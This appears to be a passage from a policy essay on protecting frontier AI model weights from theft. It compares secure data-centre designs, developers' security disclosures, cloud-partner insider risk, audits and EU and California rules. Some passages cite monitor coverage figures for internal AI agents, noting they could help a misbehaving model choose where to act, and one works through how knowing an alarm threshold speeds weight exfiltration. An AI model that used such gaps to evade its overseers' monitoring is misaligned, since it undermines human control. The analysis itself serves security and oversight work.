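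Operators also have to inspect parts for tampering before using them. But a single company can identify only some of its suppliers' suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the whole supply chain and discourage the use of Chinese parts. Operators may also need government help to vet staff, since private employers can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

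### Where the two designs differ

| | RAND's SIDC | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Running trained models | Developing, training and running models inside a company |
| Boundary | Data diodes and verified protocols | No external network connections; hardware cap on data leaving enclaves |
| Software | Fixed | Strictly controlled in enclaves, more flexible outside them |
| Aims | Secrecy and integrity | Secrecy, integrity and availability |
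| When feasible | Now, with proven technologies | Target of 2028 or 2029 |

Most of these differences follow from the first row. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research and are increasingly valuable for internal work. Researchers there must change code constantly, so the standard gives them a large protected network to work in. An SIDC only runs inference, so its designers can leave out most of that network.

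The difference in timing is harder to explain. If the SIDC also needs accelerators that can withstand a hostile server and physical attack, the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current chips would delay it too. RAND may be relying on separation and guarded buildings to make up for weaker chips. That seems reasonable against remote hackers, but an insider or equipment tampered with before delivery would already be inside those barriers. Anyone assessing a proposed SIDC should ask which accelerators it uses and what happens if one of its servers is hostile.

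### From "not yet feasible" to "can be built today"

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and knew of no working version of the HSM-like device it wanted for public services. It warned that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be."

Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, wrote in the undated essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. Nevo said no existing facility or plan could "both fully utilize and defend" frontier systems from those states' most serious operations. Nevo wanted a feasibility study, then small government-backed pilots for inference only, and finally full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars.

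The 2026 design is easier to build mainly because it does less. It no longer has to support an ordinary internet service, so it doesn't need the missing device for public services. It also doesn't have to "fully utilize" a frontier model, since it excludes training and accepts limited connections. Data diodes and formal verification existed well before 2024. RAND's claim that proven technologies are enough is therefore consistent with its earlier judgement and doesn't mean that a public chatbot can now reach SL5.

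The claim is also about a facility that still needs detailed design and prototypes, work that RAND recommends starting. Even if experienced engineers used proven parts, they could find flaws in how those parts fit together. A prototype that withstood a long attack by government specialists would be much stronger evidence than the design.

Official interest has since grown. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. According to a law firm's briefing, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft implements a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. This interest may make a pilot easier to fund and approve, but building and testing an SL5 facility would take much more work.

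### What a public chatbot would break

The next table compares assumptions from the two designs with the needs of a large public chatbot.

| Assumption | Source | Why a public chatbot breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no publicly accessible parts | SL5 Standard | Anyone with a browser can send it prompts |
| Connections are limited | RAND | Users expect immediate answers, web searches and links to other software |
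| Software stays fixed | RAND | Engineers regularly add features, repair flaws and install new models |
| Few people can enter the building | Both | Large fleets need regular repairs, sometimes by a cloud provider's staff |
| Outputs are tiny compared with the weights | SL5 Standard | Millions of replies add up to terabytes, and speech and images add more |
| Screening clears every input before it enters | SL5 Standard | Prompts arrive too quickly for people to review many of them |

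Human review of flagged prompts could require a large staff. If the 1,000-node fleet writes 500 tokens per reply, it receives about 20,000 prompts a second. Screening that flagged one prompt in 1,000 would send 20 a second for human review. At a minute each, 1,200 reviewers would have to be working at all times, and users would have to wait for their answers. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check only a sample, but the sample might not include an attacker's prompt.

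Some of the measures could still help an ordinary service. For example, a developer could put a hardware cap on the links from the nodes that hold its model weights. That alone wouldn't bring the service to SL5, because a state could attack through the other openings.

A developer could also run its public chatbot on ordinary servers and reserve the secure facility for a more dangerous model. This works only if the public model is much less capable. If the two are nearly equal, or if the developer later releases the stronger model to everyone, a state can steal the weights from the ordinary servers instead.

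## What the descriptions leave out, and what outsiders can check

Most users depend on ordinary commercial servers, and outsiders have to judge the security of those servers from what developers publish. A developer may declare a subject out of scope, visibly redact a detail, or never mention it. A declared exclusion is the most useful of these because it shows where the developer makes no claim. A redaction shows only that a detail exists. If a developer never mentions a control, the control may be missing, or it may be so routine that nobody thought to list it.

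### Subjects declared out of scope

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper on confidential inference leaves out the links between accelerators. This kept the paper manageable, but a large model can't run without those links. Each accelerator does part of the calculation and sends intermediate results to others. Those results can reveal something about the user's text, but they aren't weights. Some serving systems also send weights directly from one accelerator to another, for example to start a new copy of the model quickly. An attacker who can read an unencrypted link during that transfer gets readable weights without breaking into either accelerator's protected memory.

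A developer could therefore build everything in the paper and still leave the links between accelerators unprotected. The draft SL5 standard calls for encrypting these links, so at least some specialists consider them worth protecting. A buyer who hears that a service uses confidential computing should ask separately whether it protects these links.

Anthropic also explicitly excludes capable states and sophisticated insiders, which leaves a large gap between the security it recommends for the whole industry and the minimum it plans for itself. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says that once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It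 argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the August report, objected that ASL-3 was no longer enough. Anthropic had by then disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's answer in the August report was that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Readers may disagree about whether that justifies continuing, but they don't have to guess what Anthropic claims.

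### Details withheld

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic withheld part of its description of two-party approval, citing public safety. It also withheld the whole appendix just before the one on weight security, including the title, so readers can't tell whether the missing appendix has anything to do with security.

The August report apparently withheld more. According to a single commentary, on ai.rud.is, six of the ten listed controls had redacted caveats, and Anthropic did not identify the six. A caveat usually describes a limit on a control, so if the count is right, at least six controls probably have limits that Anthropic thought worth recording but too risky to publish. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether a caveat concerns an old storage system that staff are about to retire or an entire cloud provider.

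Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. Acceptable reasons include legal duties, public safety, privacy and the protection of trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets serves the company rather than the public, so it matters which reason Anthropic gives.

These rules make Anthropic's omissions easier to see than those of a developer that writes a short public document. Unless a company publishes a version that marks the gaps, readers can't tell whether it removed a detail or never had it.

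### Figures that none of the developers has given

None of the developers' descriptions discussed above gives the rate at which data may leave, the share of weight-holding nodes that each control covers, or the number of exceptions. These figures would help an outsider more than another list of controls.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted outgoing rate | Limits exist, no figure | Internal interfaces have a rate limit, no figure | Measures against data leaving are an example at level 3, no figure |
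| Share of serving nodes covered | Not given | Not given | Not given; the detailed account concerns one service |
| Number of exceptions | Acknowledged exceptions in 2025, no number | Acknowledged exceptions in research in 2024, no number | Not given |

Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons, a safeguard unrelated to model weights, show how large an exception can become. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they stayed off for contractors' traffic until April 2026. The setting that disabled them also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is. Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic could truthfully have listed the classifiers among its controls. A regular search for unknown exceptions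 might have found this one sooner, whereas a tally of known exceptions would have missed it.

Anthropic does publish coverage figures for another security system, its monitoring of AI agents inside the company. In February, it reported that an automated supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. In one test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. The August figures included a sampling rate of only 0.2 per cent for one category of internal traffic. Such numbers could help a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model choose where to act, yet Anthropic judged that it could release them. Disclosing the approximate share of serving machines under a bandwidth limit seems unlikely to be much more dangerous.

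### Claude on other companies' clouds

The missing details matter most where another company runs the machines, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do for some copies of Claude. In November 2025, a critic publicly argued, in four steps, that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its own security commitment.

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude was available in many regions of its partners' clouds, so its weights were presumably in many of their ordinary data centres.
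3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these partners could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and could alter the records of who had been there.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because data centres had not generally adopted the protections that Anthropic's own research recommended.

The critic didn't think such a theft was likely, because the partner would face prosecution and lose its customers' trust. But Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, with no exception for those with good reasons not to attack. The partners also compete with Anthropic in AI, so they would have more use for the weights than most companies.

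A member of Anthropic's security leadership replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every partner's cloud. Another employee replied that the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 amendment excluded sophisticated insiders. When the critic objected that a cloud provider's staff are not Anthropic's insiders, the employee said they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean only people with authorised access to the weights, so provider staff who could reach the machines without that authorisation were still in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such staff, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

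#### What the published wording settles

The dispute depends on who counts as a "sophisticated insider".

| Possible meaning | A provider's technician who can reach the machines but has no authority to access weights | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights | In scope | It must be well protected against the technician |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | Out of scope | Its promise leaves out an unknown number of people at other companies |
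| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | In scope | It must be well protected against most provider staff |

Anthropic's published definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which doesn't fit the employee's narrower explanation. But it doesn't specify whose employees can be insiders, so the other two meanings remain possible. The 2025 policy also listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, which slightly supports the critic's view that insiders work for Anthropic. In February 2026, three months after the dispute, Anthropic used almost the same definition and still put corporate espionage in scope.

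The wording therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its commitment. Even if the technician is in scope, an outsider would need to know whether the technician could get the weights, and Anthropic has not published that. Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's operators no way to log in to customers' machines, which is evidence in Anthropic's favor. The cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors are evidence for the critic's fourth step, although nobody has shown that they work on the machines that serve Claude.

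A similar accusation would be harder to make today. Anthropic has dropped the detailed list of controls that earlier policies required for ASL-3, which it found "overly rigid". It now says ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective, so it could fall short without breaking a promise. In exchange, it has promised to keep its practices in line with each Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, which in effect makes the ten controls in the report the standard to hold it to.

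#### Applying the list to a partner's machines

Anthropic gives one list of controls for all the ways it sells Claude, so a reader can't tell whether each control applies in partners' clouds. For example, only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems that contain weights. If this rule covers partners' machines, an Amazon administrator with an Amazon laptop can't log in to a server that runs Claude. If it doesn't, the list describes only Anthropic's side of the arrangement. Anthropic also supplies models for national security work in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where protection may be considerably stricter.

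Anthropic seems to regard differences between providers as a problem. According to ai.rud.is, it warned in the August report that weights are becoming harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is not equally mature. That is a reason to describe each provider's protection separately, or at least to confirm that the weakest provider meets the standard.

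OpenAI faces the same question wherever another company runs its servers, including the partner data centres it plans abroad. Google largely avoids it for Gemini because it owns most of the infrastructure and designs the TPUs, although its own technicians still need access.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some details, such as the exact threshold for an alarm, are worth hiding because they would help a thief. Suppose a developer's system raises an alarm when a node sends more than 1 megabyte a second above its normal traffic, and a thief wants to remove 125 gigabytes of compressed weights. A thief who knows the threshold can send an extra 0.9 megabytes a second and finish in about a day and a half. Without that knowledge, a cautious thief might send only 10 kilobytes a second, which would take almost five months.

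In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed installing honeypots, which are decoys, including fake model weights, that alert the security team when someone touches them. Disclosing that a company uses such decoys does little harm, though revealing their locations would make them useless. The disclosure may even help, since a thief who finds a file of weights then has to wonder whether it is real.

Anthropic's more recent reason for withholding some details is that AI models may read them. It left specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This makes sense for a system that monitors the models themselves, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a broad description of how the company protects weights from people.

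Security engineers have a long-standing rule that a system should remain safe even if an attacker knows everything about its design except the keys. By that rule, a developer should be able to publish the architecture of its serving system and keep only passwords, thresholds and unrepaired flaws secret. If publishing a general diagram would seriously endanger a service, its security probably depends too much on attackers not knowing how it works. Google came close to this level of disclosure with Private AI Compute, publishing a technical brief and the findings of consultants it had hired.

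Secrecy also makes it hard for customers to reward better protection. Two developers can both write that they limit outgoing bandwidth, even if one strictly caps every node and the other loosely caps a tenth of them. The second developer spends less and looks just as safe. Developers also decide what to redact, so they can withhold embarrassing facts for the same stated reason as dangerous ones.

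### The available checks

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps without sensitive details being published, by relying on someone who has seen those details. What that person examines varies considerably from check to check.

| Check | What the checker examines | What a good result shows about weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the controls a company described worked over a period | The company followed its own rules, if serving machines were included | Whether the rules would stop a capable thief |
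| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company manages information security | It has a process for finding and treating risks | How strong any particular control is |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | It assigns responsibility for AI risks | Most questions about theft |
| Penetration test | Whether hired experts can break in | They failed to do so within their time and rules | Routes they had no permission or time to try |
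| External review of a Risk Report | The company's evidence and reasoning | An informed outsider finds the conclusions reasonable | Whether the controls work, unless the reviewer tests them |
| Attestation open to outsiders | Which software a machine has started | The machine runs a version that others can inspect | Machines without attestation, and who can change the key policy |

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Aligning with a standard is different from passing an audit against it, so a customer should ask for the certificates and the full SOC 2 report. Their scope matters most, because a certificate could cover a company's offices and customer database but leave out a partner's data centre.

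#### Penetration tests

A penetration test comes closest to showing customers whether the defenses would stop an attack, but companies rarely publish the results. In 2024, for example, OpenAI mentioned an outside test of its research environment but left out the findings. The same year, Anthropic planned to hire a range of outside testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by insiders and tampering with software from suppliers. A test that starts with an insider's permissions would be particularly useful, because one that starts outside the company may be stopped by the first defense and leave the inner ones untested.

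Companies can publish useful information about a security test without releasing the full findings. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed that a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had repaired some of them. A similar disclosure about the serving machines, covering how long a test lasted, whether it succeeded and whether repairs remained, would be better evidence about their security than a long list of controls.

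#### Reviews of the Risk Reports

Anthropic's rules for an external review are fairly strict. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, sees the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publishes an assessment. Anthropic also asks the reviewer to judge whether its public redactions are reasonable. The reviewer could tell the public whether the missing caveats on the ten controls matter without revealing the caveats.

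The policy requires such a review only when a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public report also leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review at any time. thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

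The criteria for choosing reviewers also suit reviews of model behaviour better than reviews of weight security. Reviewers must have significant experience in testing for dangerous AI capabilities, but the criteria include nothing about data centres or hardware. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, so it could give the security appendix to a specialist.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives an example of this access. For the review, Anthropic shared that section of an earlier report, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and a private document of further evidence. The review covered the automation of research, so it is not evidence about how weights are protected.

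Anthropic's other checks are mostly internal or procedural. It shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report problems anonymously. This guards against an outright lie, but outsiders may not hear about a disagreement. About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the procedures produced good security.

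Anthropic assesses its own progress on longer-term security research. In October 2026, it reported that it had broadly achieved the first goal of its "moonshot" projects by building a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices (Anthropic, 2026). The prototype may be valuable, but outsiders have only Anthropic's report as evidence that it met the goal.

### What the law and official guidance require

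The EU and California require large developers to address the theft of weights, but neither requires them to publish enough for a customer to judge how well they have done so.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. Under the code, a developer sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop, including outside groups and insiders. The code's measures for protecting weights include encryption, limits on physical access and, where appropriate, attested TEEs while the model is running. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

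These duties last until the developer releases the weights for public download or securely deletes them. Under the code, the weights behind a public chatbot are therefore still unreleased, because users can query the model but can't download it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the code, so the framework's ambiguous phrase "unreleased model weights" probably includes weights on the machines that serve the model.

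The fuller documents go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove details if publishing them would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets. METR (2025) has published an example framework based mainly on the code, with placeholders for a company to fill in, so a framework that follows the code's structure is only weak evidence of original security work.

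California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers can redact details for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, but must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so the state can punish a false claim even though the public can't easily detect one.

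Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company addresses regulatory requirements that go beyond the scaling policy in separate documents, so anyone checking its legal duties should read the compliance framework.

The EU and California have different rules on reporting a theft, and neither guarantees that customers would find out. Under the EU code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. In California, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might not meet that test for years, if ever.

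NIST's July 2026 draft analysis of AI data centres covers the buildings and infrastructure that developers often leave to their providers. It could give a developer and its cloud partners a common set of threats to work through, which would help in a dispute like the one over Claude. But mentioning the draft does not show that a company has passed any test.

### Questions that would reveal little to an attacker

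A developer could answer the following questions publicly without giving away a password, a threshold or the location of a weak machine.

- Do the listed controls apply to every machine that holds readable weights, including those run by cloud partners?
- Does "insider" include a partner's employees, and are its data-centre technicians in scope?
- To the nearest quarter, what share of weight-holding nodes does each main control cover?
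- Does the developer encrypt the links between accelerators?
- Can any one person change the rules that release the weights or their keys?
- Does the developer count outgoing data across the whole fleet as well as at each node?
- How many approved exceptions were open at the start and end of the year, and how old is the oldest?
- Do its certificates and audit reports cover the machines that serve the public?
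- When did outsiders last try to steal weights from a production serving machine, did they succeed, and has the developer repaired what they found?

A developer should answer the last question only after fixing any serious flaw. The answer about coverage could also encourage a thief if the share of protected machines is low, but the thief would still have to find the unprotected ones, and customers would have good reason to want the share to rise.
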